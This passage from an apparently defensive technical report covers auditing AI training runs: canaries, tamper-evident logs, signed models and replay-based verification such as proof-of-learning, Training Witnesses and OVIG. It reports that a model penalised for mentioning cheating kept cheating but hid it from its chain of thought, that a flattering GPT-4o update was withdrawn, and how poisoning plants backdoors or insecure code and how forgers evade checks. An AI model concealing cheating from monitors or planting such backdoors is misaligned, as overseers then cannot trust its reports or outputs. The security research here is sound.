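The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, the model mostly went back to its old answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned items, half of the log, the false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. After the attack, 60% of the model's solutions switched off the check that a website is genuine when fetching data from it. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to replace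 a fact.

They also repeated the invented-animal test with a second training method, DPO, and reported poisoned answers on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones. They call this comparable to the main result, but both rates are far below the 65% reported there. They trained only small open models, so the attack may not get past a commercial service's filters. The code result is the most worrying because it appeared in open-ended use and needed only 200 poisoned items.

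### Diagnostics that become training targets

A diagnostic is informative because it usually correlates with a quality the developer cares about, such as the honesty or usefulness of the model's answers. Once training rewards the diagnostic itself, the model can improve its score without improving that quality. Papernot quotes the economist Charles Goodhart on this problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

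This can happen without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The company later said that a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had probably contributed.

The same concern applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read it to look for signs of cheating. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalized a model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score answers during reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the graders can't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look good. This protection is incomplete because rewards for the answer can still affect the reasoning that leads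 to it.

### Controls on audit data and feedback

The safest place for canaries is a separate copy of the model, trained with the same settings and then deleted, because nothing in the audit data can then reach users. But this doubles the cost of training, which may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run but is probably too expensive for a frontier model's main run. Mitchell and colleagues recommend putting canaries in the real run, partly to save that cost and partly because the audit then measures the model that the company will release. A dishonest company could also give an audit copy more privacy protection than the released model. For small fine-tuning runs on sensitive data, a separate copy still seems better if the auditor can check that both runs used the same code and settings.

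If canaries do go into the real run, the developer can limit their number. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, set such a limit in advance when they audited a system that produces synthetic text from users' private data. In each round, the system shows users a bank of candidate texts and counts, with added noise, which ones resemble their own. The auditor could replace 64 of the 8,192 candidates, or about 0.8%. Random strings gave a lower bound of about 1.1, against a theoretical limit of 1.695. The best attack with natural text gave 0.56 on restaurant and shop reviews and 0.68 on tweets. The quality of the synthetic text held up over several rounds.

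A limit of 1% may protect a model's quality, but it does little to stop a backdoor, which in the 250-document study needed a far smaller share of the data. A limit on the number of canaries has the same problem, because the audits described above used thousands and a backdoor may need only a few hundred. The developer therefore has to check what the canaries contain as well as how many there are. A backdoor needs many examples that teach the same thing, so a batch of canaries that share a phrase or a label is suspicious. Dagréou and colleagues found that canaries should also differ from each other for the audit to work. But auditors sometimes repeat a canary on purpose to test how well a secret shared by several people would stay hidden, and the developer would have to allow for that.

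Signed labels let a developer tell approved audit data from anything else in the dataset. The auditor signs each canary with a private key, and the program that assembles the data rejects any canary without a valid signature. After the run, investigators looking for poison can set the known canaries aside. The labels must not reach the training code, because a developer who can recognize canaries during the run could skip them, and the audit would then find no leakage. One solution is to keep the signed list in a separate system that strips the labels before training, and to give an outside party a hash of the list beforehand. The auditor's guesses are worthless if whoever makes them has seen the coin flips, so the developer should withhold that part of the list from them until the guesses are submitted. Signatures don't protect against a dishonest auditor, who can sign a harmful canary.

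For the second kind of loop, the most useful control is a set of held-out diagnostics that never affect data selection, stopping or rewards. A different team should run them on its own copy of the test data, so that someone who tampers with the training metrics can't also alter the held-out results. General knowledge questions would have missed the invented-animal attack, so the held-out tests should include open questions and coding tasks on the subjects that recent feedback covers. The developer also has to use these tests sparingly, because changing the training each time a held-out score is low gradually trains the model on that score.

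Feedback logs also need a limit per user. If no account can contribute more than five votes to a training run, an attacker needs at least 40 accounts to contribute 200 poisoned votes. A determined attacker could get that many without much difficulty, but the company could then look for a group of similar accounts.

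## Making the training record hard to alter

An auditor who relies on a canary list or a log of user votes needs to know that nobody has edited it. Embrace the Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* describes an attacker who replaces a model file with a backdoored copy and then denies it. A standard Linux tool can log the time, account and program behind every access to the file. But the attacker may be able to edit that log too, so the series recommends quickly sending the entries to another machine.

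Whoever runs the other machine could still edit them. Tamper-evident logging doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people find out that it happened.

### Chaining the entries

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The training software hashes each log entry $e_i$, then hashes the result together with the previous value in the chain:

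$$h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(e_i)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each $h_i$ therefore depends on every entry up to that point. The software signs the latest value with a private key and deposits it with someone the developer doesn't control, such as an auditor.

Suppose someone interfered with the run, causing the loss to jump at step 2,000, and now wants to hide the jump. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

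| Original entry | Original chain | Edited entry | Recomputed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000, loss 2.31 | 4f1c | Step 1,000, loss 2.31 | 4f1c |
| Step 2,000, loss 3.87 | a09e | Step 2,000, loss 2.07 | 71d3 |
| Step 3,000, loss 1.94 | 5b62 | Step 3,000, loss 1.94 | e8f0 |

If the saboteur changes only the middle entry, that entry no longer matches its stored value, a09e. If they also recompute the values from there on, the log is consistent again but ends in e8f0. The auditor can detect the change by comparing this with the original final value, 5b62. The comparison can't recover the original entry, so it's worth keeping a second copy of the log.

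The signature stops an intruder without the key from sending the auditor a false value, but the developer has the key and could sign a rewritten log. The outside deposit protects against this only if somebody keeps it. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes such a log for tools that language models use, and its guarantee depends on the hashes being preserved and exported.

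The choice of recipient also matters. Amazon's CloudTrail service records activity in customers' cloud accounts and provides hashes for checking the logs, but Amazon runs the service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this arrangement fails when the operator is a party to a dispute. CloudTrail might be good enough for a start-up that rents machines from Amazon, but not for a model that Amazon itself trained.

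FG-Trac, the system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), stores its hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each addition to the blockchain is the same small size, however many log entries it covers. The log itself is stored elsewhere and grows with every event.

### Short proofs with Merkle trees

To check an early entry against the end of a hash chain, an auditor needs the hash of every later entry. For a log with a million entries, those hashes can take up 32 MB.

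A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes the entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes $a_1$ to $a_4$, the root is

$$R = H\big(H(a_1 \| a_2)\,\|\,H(a_3 \| a_4)\big)$$

The developer signs and deposits $R$. To show that the third entry is in the log, they send the auditor the entry, $a_4$ and $H(a_1 \| a_2)$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $a_3$, hashes $a_3$ together with $a_4$, hashes $H(a_1 \| a_2)$ together with the result, and checks that the final hash matches $R$.

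The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. Twenty levels are enough for a million training steps because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

A similar proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. According to *Right to History* (2026), a design by Crosby and Wallach needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

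Merkle trees can also reduce how many checkpoints a developer has to keep. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training runs, records one root for all the checkpoints of an epoch. It then keeps only the segments drawn for checking, so it never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints. The draw has to come after the developer deposits the root, because otherwise the developer could falsify the segments that nobody will check.

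### What can still go wrong

Hashing makes later changes to a log detectable, but it can't confirm that the entries were accurate when they were recorded, so someone also has to compare the log with the training run itself, for example by repeating part of the run.

The developer can also leave entries out. If the software writes a numbered entry every 1,000 steps, an auditor who finds step 41,000 followed by step 43,000 can ask what happened to step 42,000. But a job that the developer never logged leaves no gap, so the auditor needs records from another source, such as the cloud provider's bills, to find it.

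Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter log in which all the hashes still match. Frequent deposits limit the damage. If the software makes a deposit every hour, an intruder can remove up to an hour of entries that no deposit covers, compared with up to a minute if it makes one every minute. The auditor also has to treat a late deposit as a warning. In the training ledger described in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the final fingerprint includes the total number of entries, so a log with its end cut off would have the wrong count.

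A dishonest developer could keep two logs, one for the regulator that omits a controversial dataset and a full one for business partners. Both would pass every check described so far. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, faces the same problem. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), Certificate Transparency's designers wanted users to compare the signed roots they had received, but left the method for later work. Syta and colleagues then proposed that several independent witnesses sign each new root before anyone accepts it. If the witnesses first check that the new root extends the last one they signed, the developer can't get signatures for two conflicting logs unless enough witnesses are dishonest.

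Someone who steals the signing key can sign false entries. Schneier and Kelsey's method limits this by changing the secret key after every entry:

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

The software uses key $K_i$ to compute an authentication code for entry $i$, then deletes the key. A thief who steals key 500 can compute key 501 but not key 499, so they can't forge the code for an earlier entry. The auditor, who has kept the first key secure, can recompute all the codes. Investigators can't rely on anything the machine writes after the theft, so they also need outside timestamps to show which entries came before the theft.

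### Committing to data without revealing it

Developers sometimes need to fix information before a run without showing it to anyone yet. They can do this with a commitment:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the information, such as the data order, and $r$ is a random value called the salt. The developer deposits $c$ before training. To open the commitment later, they reveal $r$ and $m$, and the auditor checks that they hash to $c$.

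Without the salt, an attacker could guess what the developer committed to. For example, a 32-bit random seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. A single graphics processor can compute a billion hashes per second, so an attacker could try them all in under five seconds. Someone who knew everything in a patient's record except a yes-or-no diagnosis would need at most two guesses. A random 32-byte salt makes guessing infeasible. Each record needs its own salt, because opening a commitment reveals the salt, and an attacker could then use it to guess any other record that shared it.

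Opening a commitment to the data order reveals the whole order, although the developer can list the examples by number to avoid showing their contents. A dataset is easier to reveal in part. If the developer builds a Merkle tree from separately salted documents, they can open one document and show the auditor only its text, salt and position, plus the few hashes in the proof. This can prove that the document was in the dataset, but proving that a document was absent is harder and may require opening the whole list.

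The developer should hash each document's text. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* commits to a list of document IDs, and the auditor recomputes the root from that list. Unless an ID is derived from the text, a developer could replace the text, keep the ID and still pass this check. The auditor also recomputes the hash chain, compares the starting and final weights with their commitments, and looks for inconsistencies in the recorded metrics.

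Someone planning the ordering attack described by Shumailov and colleagues could commit to the harmful data order in advance, so a commitment alone doesn't prevent the attack. To prevent it, the developer first commits to the dataset and to a secret random number, and the auditor then supplies another random number. The training software derives the seed for the data order from both numbers, so neither side can choose the order alone. The developer commits to the dataset first because a developer who already knew the seed could number the examples to get the order they wanted.

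### Atlas

Tracking tools such as Weights & Biases typically store information that nobody has authenticated. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that produces signed records at every stage, from preparing the data to releasing the model. The system is meant mainly for cases where one company trains a model on another company's machines.

Suppose a bank hires a contractor to fine-tune a model on the bank's data. A program called the attestation client runs alongside the training job. It hashes every input, including the dataset, the starting model and the settings, and a verification service compares the hashes with the values the bank expects. During training, the client records changes to the weights and settings. At the end, it hashes the finished model and signs all the hashes together with its record of the run.

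Each signed record also contains the hashes of the signed records for its inputs. This lets the bank trace the finished model back through fine-tuning to data preparation, and see whether the contractor skipped a stage or used a different dataset.

The training job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the contractor's administrators should not be able to read or alter. The prototype uses Intel's version, TDX. The hardware generates the signing key and provides evidence of which software was running, so an administrator who changed the training code should not be able to obtain a valid record for the original code.

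Atlas stores the signed records and expected hashes in a transparency log, an append-only log that outsiders can check. The log is built as a Merkle tree. The prototype extends Rekor, an existing open-source log, and accepts only records with valid signatures and hardware evidence. Each stage can have its own tree, with later trees including the root of the earlier one, so a verifier doesn't have to search one enormous log.

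Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of the time needed to produce the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The researchers call these measurements preliminary. The models were small, and Atlas did not yet support training across several protected machines, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to how much Atlas would slow a run on thousands of processors.

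The hardware evidence also left out much of the machine, because GPUs and other accelerators, which do most of the calculations in a large run, had limited support for it when the paper was written. Atlas assumes that the processor has no known flaws and that the operators of the log and the verification service are honest. It doesn't address physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

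For convenience, the prototype put the verification service inside the attestation client. An auditor would want them separate, because otherwise an intruder who took over the client could also control the checks. Even a perfect version would not reveal whether someone had poisoned the bank's dataset before it was hashed.

Intel Labs has since released part of the system as a free tool, *Atlas CLI*. Its documentation describes version 0.3.0 as unstable and not intended for production use, so Atlas is evidence that the design can work, but not a product that developers can rely on.

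### Signed models

Developers have made more progress with signing finished models. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (4 April 2025), Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The tool works with models of any file format and size.

The tool records the hash of every file in the model in a manifest, then signs the manifest. A user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The manifest covers settings files as well as weights, so the hashes would not match if an intruder had added malicious code to a settings file, as in the NeMo flaw. The check would not detect malicious code that the developer who signed the model had added before signing.

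*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider can alter the model between the end of training and publication, and the signature will cover the altered version.

A stolen signing key that stays valid for years gives the thief a long time to sign malicious files, so OpenSSF's tool supports certificates that expire soon after use. The tool can also record each signature in a log called Rekor, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. A developer who watches the log could notice signatures that nobody on the team made.

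Signing protects users from a model altered by a compromised distributor only if they check the signature and know whose signature to expect, so CoSAI goes too far when it claims that signing completely eliminates this risk.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF says it has also added model signing to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Both are important distributors, but neither example shows how many users check the signatures.

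Signing during training seems to be much rarer. Sun (2026), a security researcher at Dell, said in a conference talk that current practice still has gaps, including unsigned models and training histories that people can alter unnoticed. Sun's system uses adapters that put events from MLflow into signed records, so a team could make its training history tamper-evident without replacing its tracking server.

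### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. The main framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), sorts build systems into levels. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and authenticates the statement. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing credentials out of reach of the code that runs during the build.

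An attack on TanStack, a family of web programming packages, showed why the difference matters. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. The attackers had planted files in a cache that the project's build system reused, and then taken a publishing token from the running build.

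In the TanStack attack on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, the malicious packages carried valid provenance because they came from the project's real build system. A user who checked for a signed statement would have found one. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm. SLSA (2026) puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2 and argues that the attackers exploited the isolation missing at that level.

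In 2026 Chainguard, which sells secured software containers, announced in *Proven, not promised* that its containers had reached SLSA Level 3. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate set of levels for protecting source code. These levels address a different gap, since a build system can faithfully build and sign malicious code from a hijacked account.

A separate service should hold the key that signs training records, because if the training process holds it, a malicious hook or package can sign any record. The service should also hash the files itself where it can, although it still has to accept some figures, such as the loss, from the training code.

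### Deleting personal data

A permanent log can conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people this right in certain circumstances. If a permanent log contains a patient's record, the hospital can't remove it without breaking the chain.

The usual answer is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the data in ordinary storage. FG-Trac stores a hash on the blockchain and the log entries elsewhere, although its stated reason is to avoid storing large volumes of data on the blockchain. When the patient asks for deletion, the hospital erases the record and the salt hashed with it. The hash remains, so the rest of the log can still be verified, but without the salt nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what the record contained.

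This works only if every copy of the salt is deleted, including those in backups and any that an auditor received. A hash without a salt gives much weaker protection because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches, so it may still count as personal data. File names and web addresses in the log can also identify people.

Deleting a record from the training data also prevents auditors from repeating any training step that used it, although they can start again from the next checkpoint. If the run made several passes through the data, each pass has such a gap. Deletion doesn't remove the record's influence from the model, and the finished weights and old checkpoints may contain memorized parts of it.

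A dishonest developer could use a deletion request as an excuse to destroy evidence. Someone who had poisoned the data might also ask the developer to erase the poisoned pages as personal data. To make this harder, the developer can log each deletion as a new entry with its date and legal reason, and have someone outside the training team approve it. If an investigation is under way, the developer may need legal advice on whether they can keep a restricted copy of the data until it ends.

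## Checking that the record matches the run

A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false from the start. A verifier can check whether training happened as recorded by replaying it, which means loading a checkpoint, repeating the next steps with the recorded data and settings, and comparing the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Replaying a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so verifiers normally replay only part of it.

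### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned replay into a protocol. It was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, and to let a company check training it had outsourced to other people's machines.

During the run, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The verifier first checks the starting weights. Most runs start from random weights, so it tests whether the recorded ones look like draws from the claimed distribution. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. If the run started from an existing model, the trainer has to supply a proof for that model too.

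The verifier then replays a few segments from each epoch, choosing those in which the weights moved furthest. A forger who wants to save work may have to cover a lot of distance in a few jumps, and errors are easiest to spot there. A segment passes if

$$d(W',\,W) \le \delta$$

where $W'$ stands for the weights at the end of the replay, $W$ for the recorded weights, $d$ for a measure of distance and $\delta$ for the tolerance. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record that passes would take at least as much computation as training the model.

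### Why identical runs differ

The tolerance usually can't be zero, because two machines can get different answers from the same calculation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

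A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their results. Different GPUs, and different software on the same GPU, may combine them in a different order, which can change the total slightly because of rounding. Every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so these small discrepancies can build up over a segment.

The verifier therefore has to set $\delta$ above the largest difference that hardware causes between an honest run and its replay. A forger can then record any weights within $\delta$ of the replayed ones, and can do so in every segment.

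### Forging a proof

Five months after the protocol appeared, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed how to exploit this leeway in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their attacker has the finished model and a dataset, and wants to forge a record of having trained the model.

For example, an attacker might steal a model whose single weight is 1.0 and forge a training record for a verifier who accepts differences of up to 0.1. The attacker starts the record at 0.2 and lists checkpoints of 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0. They then make small changes to the training examples until the gradient is almost zero, so that training on them leaves the weight unchanged. A verifier who replays the segment starting at 0.3 gets 0.3 instead of the recorded 0.4, and accepts the segment because the difference is within the tolerance.

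With a real network, the attacker also has to pass the test on the starting weights. They draw random weights from the right distribution and rearrange them, putting the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The distribution stays correct, but the starting point is as close to the stolen model as those values allow.

The honest run on the CIFAR-10 images took 78,000 gradient computations. The main attack took 31 per forged step, and just over 1,000 forged steps were enough, so the forgery took about 40% of the honest run's computation. The altered images looked the same as the originals. The forged record also matched its own replay more closely than the honest record did, so a tighter tolerance would have rejected the honest record before the forged one. The attack also worked on two other image datasets.

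The attack works only if the attacker can alter the data. If the verifier already has a trusted hash of the dataset, the altered images won't match it. Zhang and colleagues thought it realistic that the verifier wouldn't have one, for example if two hospitals that had shared data both claimed to have trained the same model. In an audit, a commitment to the dataset helps only if the developer made it before they had the model. Otherwise a developer could secretly train on forbidden data, alter a permitted dataset to fit the result, deposit its hash and then pretend to start the run.

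A second attack paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), came from the research group that devised the protocol. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey, cites both papers as showing that false proofs can take little computation to generate. It describes the flaws found in the second as "systemic vulnerabilities" and says that fixing them depends on a better understanding of optimization. To exclude every forgery, a verifier would need to know which sequences of weights honest training can produce, and nobody has a theory that determines this for deep networks.

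### Memorization tests and exact replay

One later attempt to avoid the tolerance problem was proof-of-training-data, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* proposed in 2023. It relies on a short-lived form of memorization, in which a model's loss on an example is unusually low for a while after training on it. A verifier with the checkpoint from step 10,000 can test whether the examples listed just before that step show this dip. If the trainer used other data, the dip should be missing.

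This test needs far less replay and is well suited to checking whether the trainer used the listed data. It is much worse at detecting added data. If the trainer used all the listed documents and added some poisoned ones, the listed documents would still show the dip.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes eliminating rounding differences between machines by having the trainer log its rounding decisions. Suppose the trainer's machine computes 2.4999 and the verifier's computes 2.5001. Rounding to whole numbers would give 2 and 3, but the verifier follows the trainer's logged decision to round down and also gets 2. If the log covers every such case, the two machines reach identical weights. The verifier can then require an exact match, with no margin of error for a forger to exploit.

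The log requires a lot of computation and storage because it has to cover the whole path through the model, even when the run trains only a small part of it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one fine-tuning setup, the method added 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG's own system and needed nearly 1,150 times as much storage. Those figures come from the designers of a rival method, but it is plausible that the method needs more of both.

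### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose a record contains $k$ false steps and the verifier replays each step with probability $p$. One false step escapes with probability $1-p$, and all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% of steps | Chance of detection, replaying 5% of steps |
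|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A cheap check can thus expose a trainer who cheats often, but it will probably miss one who cheats once.

The calculation assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it, that the verifier selects steps independently, and that the trainer must commit to the record before learning which steps will be checked. Proof-of-learning breaks the last assumption because it checks the segments in which the weights changed most, and anyone who knows the checkpoints can work out which those are.

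The trainer must also get only one attempt. If 300 steps are false and the verifier replays 1% of steps, a false record passes about 5% of the time, so a trainer who could quietly discard failed attempts would need about 20 attempts on average to pass. The verifier should count an abandoned run as a failure.

For poisoning, the formula depends on the number of false steps, which can be much smaller than the number of poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. If a trainer adds one undeclared document to each of 250 batches, a verifier who replays 1% of steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one false step. If the trainer puts ten in each of 25 batches, the chance falls to 22%. Concentrating the documents in fewer batches did little to weaken one of the backdoors in those experiments, so a careful attacker would probably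 do it. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 25 false steps, the verifier would have to replay about 11% of the run.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma built a system that records every training step and replays about 1% of them (*Training Witnesses*, 2026). They designed it mainly for research papers, so that readers can check what a model was trained on without repeating the training.

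After every step, the system computes a sketch of the weights, which is a much smaller set of numbers, and records only a hash of the sketch. Keeping the full weights each time would be impractical. The largest model tested has 2.02 billion weights, so one copy takes about 4 GB at two bytes per weight.

To make a sketch, the system multiplies each row of weights by fixed random numbers and adds up the results. For example, a row of (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) with multipliers of (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. If a trainer raises the first weight to 0.6, the sum becomes 1.1, which exposes the change. To hide it, the trainer has to adjust another weight, such as by lowering the second to 0.3. With ten sets of multipliers, the trainer has to alter at least eleven weights in the row to hide a change.

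For each step, the system records hashes of the batch, the weight sketches before and after the update, and the optimizer's state before and after, all in a signed hash chain. The sketch after one step has to match the sketch before the next, so a trainer who swaps in other weights between steps will break the match unless the sketch misses the change. Anyone with the finished model can also compute its sketch and look for it in the chain. Without this check, a trainer could record an honest run and release a different model, and replay would find no false steps.

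After recording a step's result, the system hashes the entries so far to decide whether to replay that step. It replays the chosen steps on the trainer's own machine with the same compiled program, so each replayed result should match the recorded one exactly. The system therefore needs neither a wide tolerance nor a large archive of checkpoints.

Replay compares the whole optimizer state, but for the weights it compares only the sketch and one randomly chosen weight. The detection formula therefore overstates what Liu and Sharma have proved about changes that the sketch misses. For such a change, the guaranteed chance of detection at one step is only

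$$p\,\frac{G}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $G$ is the smallest number that the hidden change must alter. With ten sets of multipliers, a change to one row in a model of 100 million weights gives 1% × 11/100,000,000, or about one in a billion.

Liu and Sharma tested this gap on a model with 100 million weights. Knowing all the multipliers, they tried to alter the model's behaviour on chosen text while leaving the sketch unchanged. The sketch detected every altered model they report. This is good evidence that the sketch resists this particular attack, though someone may find a better one.

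In the researchers' data tests, the system almost always detected swapped, added and removed training sequences at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. Proof-of-training-data did poorly on added sequences. But the researchers spread their changes evenly through the run, which creates many false steps. If an attacker concentrated the changes in fewer steps, the odds of detection would be lower, as the table shows.

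The system lengthened the run with 2.02 billion weights by at most 19% and increased its memory use by at most 11%. Many academic projects could accept that overhead. But the run used two GPUs, and part of the recording work overlapped with communication between them, so the overhead on a cluster of thousands is hard to predict.

The larger doubt is that the replay and the signing both happen on a machine controlled by the trainer, whom the verifier doesn't trust. In the version that Liu and Sharma use for their proofs, a cryptographic proof shows that the recording program ran correctly. The fast version, which produced the figures above, replaces that proof with obfuscation, which scrambles the program to make it hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record. A trainer who managed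 any of these could sign any record they liked, despite the sketches and replays.

The trainer has the obfuscated program and can study it for as long as they want. Liu and Sharma gave a copy to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise and don't claim that the program is fully secure. Relying on the obfuscation seems acceptable for a leaderboard of research models, where cheating brings modest rewards, but much riskier for a regulator checking a large company, which could have specialists work on breaking it for months. Keeping the signing key in protected hardware, as Atlas does, would be an obvious improvement, although the verifier would then depend on the hardware's security.

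### OVIG

OVIG leaves the replay to independent machines and tries to set a better tolerance. It is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. After training, the provider posts hashes of its checkpoints on a blockchain, and a committee then replays randomly chosen segments of the training run.

Before the job starts, someone runs a short stretch of honest training on several kinds of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ between them. These measurements set the limits for later checks. When the committee replays a segment, it computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the weights its replay reached and one at the weights the provider recorded. The median difference between the two gradients has to stay below one limit, the 90th percentile below another, and so on up to the largest difference.

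Checking only the Euclidean distance between two gradients can miss a large change in a few entries. Suppose a gradient has 10,000 entries and honest machines differ by up to 0.001 on each. The distance between their gradients can then reach 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. A provider who changes only one entry, by 0.09, stays within that distance, but the change is 90 times the 0.001 limit on the largest single difference.

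Su and colleagues tested the method on two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5), using ten types of GPU. The limits rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments, even before the researchers tripled them as a safety margin. With this margin, limits calibrated on one dataset rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments from another. The method caught every shortcut they tried, including skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, training at lower precision and altering the inputs.

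They also tried a subtler attack that nudges each update towards a chosen wrong answer as strongly as the verifier's limits allow. The table shows how often it changed the model's answer when the verifier used a single distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning.

| Model | 1-step segments | 10-step segments | 100-step segments | 2,000-step segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
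| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer segments need a wider tolerance because differences unrelated to tampering have more time to build up, but this also gives an attacker more room. Under OVIG's limits, the attack never succeeded at any segment length tested. With a memorization test modelled on proof-of-training-data, it succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the same rate as with no check. Ordinary benchmarks also failed to reveal the attack. In a separate test on ResNet-152, it changed all ten target answers while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

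The system added 14.3% to the computation with five committee members replaying 5% of the segments. This estimate leaves out the initial calibration and applies to a small job that trained about 25 million of the 4 billion weights in Qwen3-4B. For a million training steps, the provider would need 90.6 TiB of storage with one-step segments but only about 46 GiB with 2,000-step segments.

The perfect score applies only to segments that the committee replays. If a provider tampers with one segment, there is a 95% chance that the committee won't replay it, even if it contains 2,000 altered steps. OVIG therefore requires the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if caught. In the paper's example, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

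That sum would not deter someone who wants to plant a backdoor. Let $V$ be what a successful attack is worth to the provider beyond the payment for the job. Under OVIG's rules, $V$ adds

$$\frac{1-0.05}{0.05-0.005}\,V \approx 21\,V$$

to the deposit needed, where 0.05 is the chance of detection and 0.005 is the chance of wrongly punishing an honest provider. A backdoor worth $1 million to the provider would call for an extra deposit of about $21 million. The scheme makes sense against a contractor who cuts corners to save money, but not against a well-funded saboteur.

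### SciCheck

*SciCheck* combines replay with a statistical test. One scientist first posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, model and settings. A second scientist trains a reference model from the same blueprint to learn what normal gradient statistics look like, then checks the submitted statistics and replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

The system's designers tested it on three small networks with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Dishonest runs flipped the signs of gradients, used wrong labels, or skipped part of the training and filled in the record with copied statistics. The combined check caught every run of the first two kinds. Its F1 score, which combines missed cheats and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 across the networks. It rejected no honest runs on two networks and 4.4% of them on the third.

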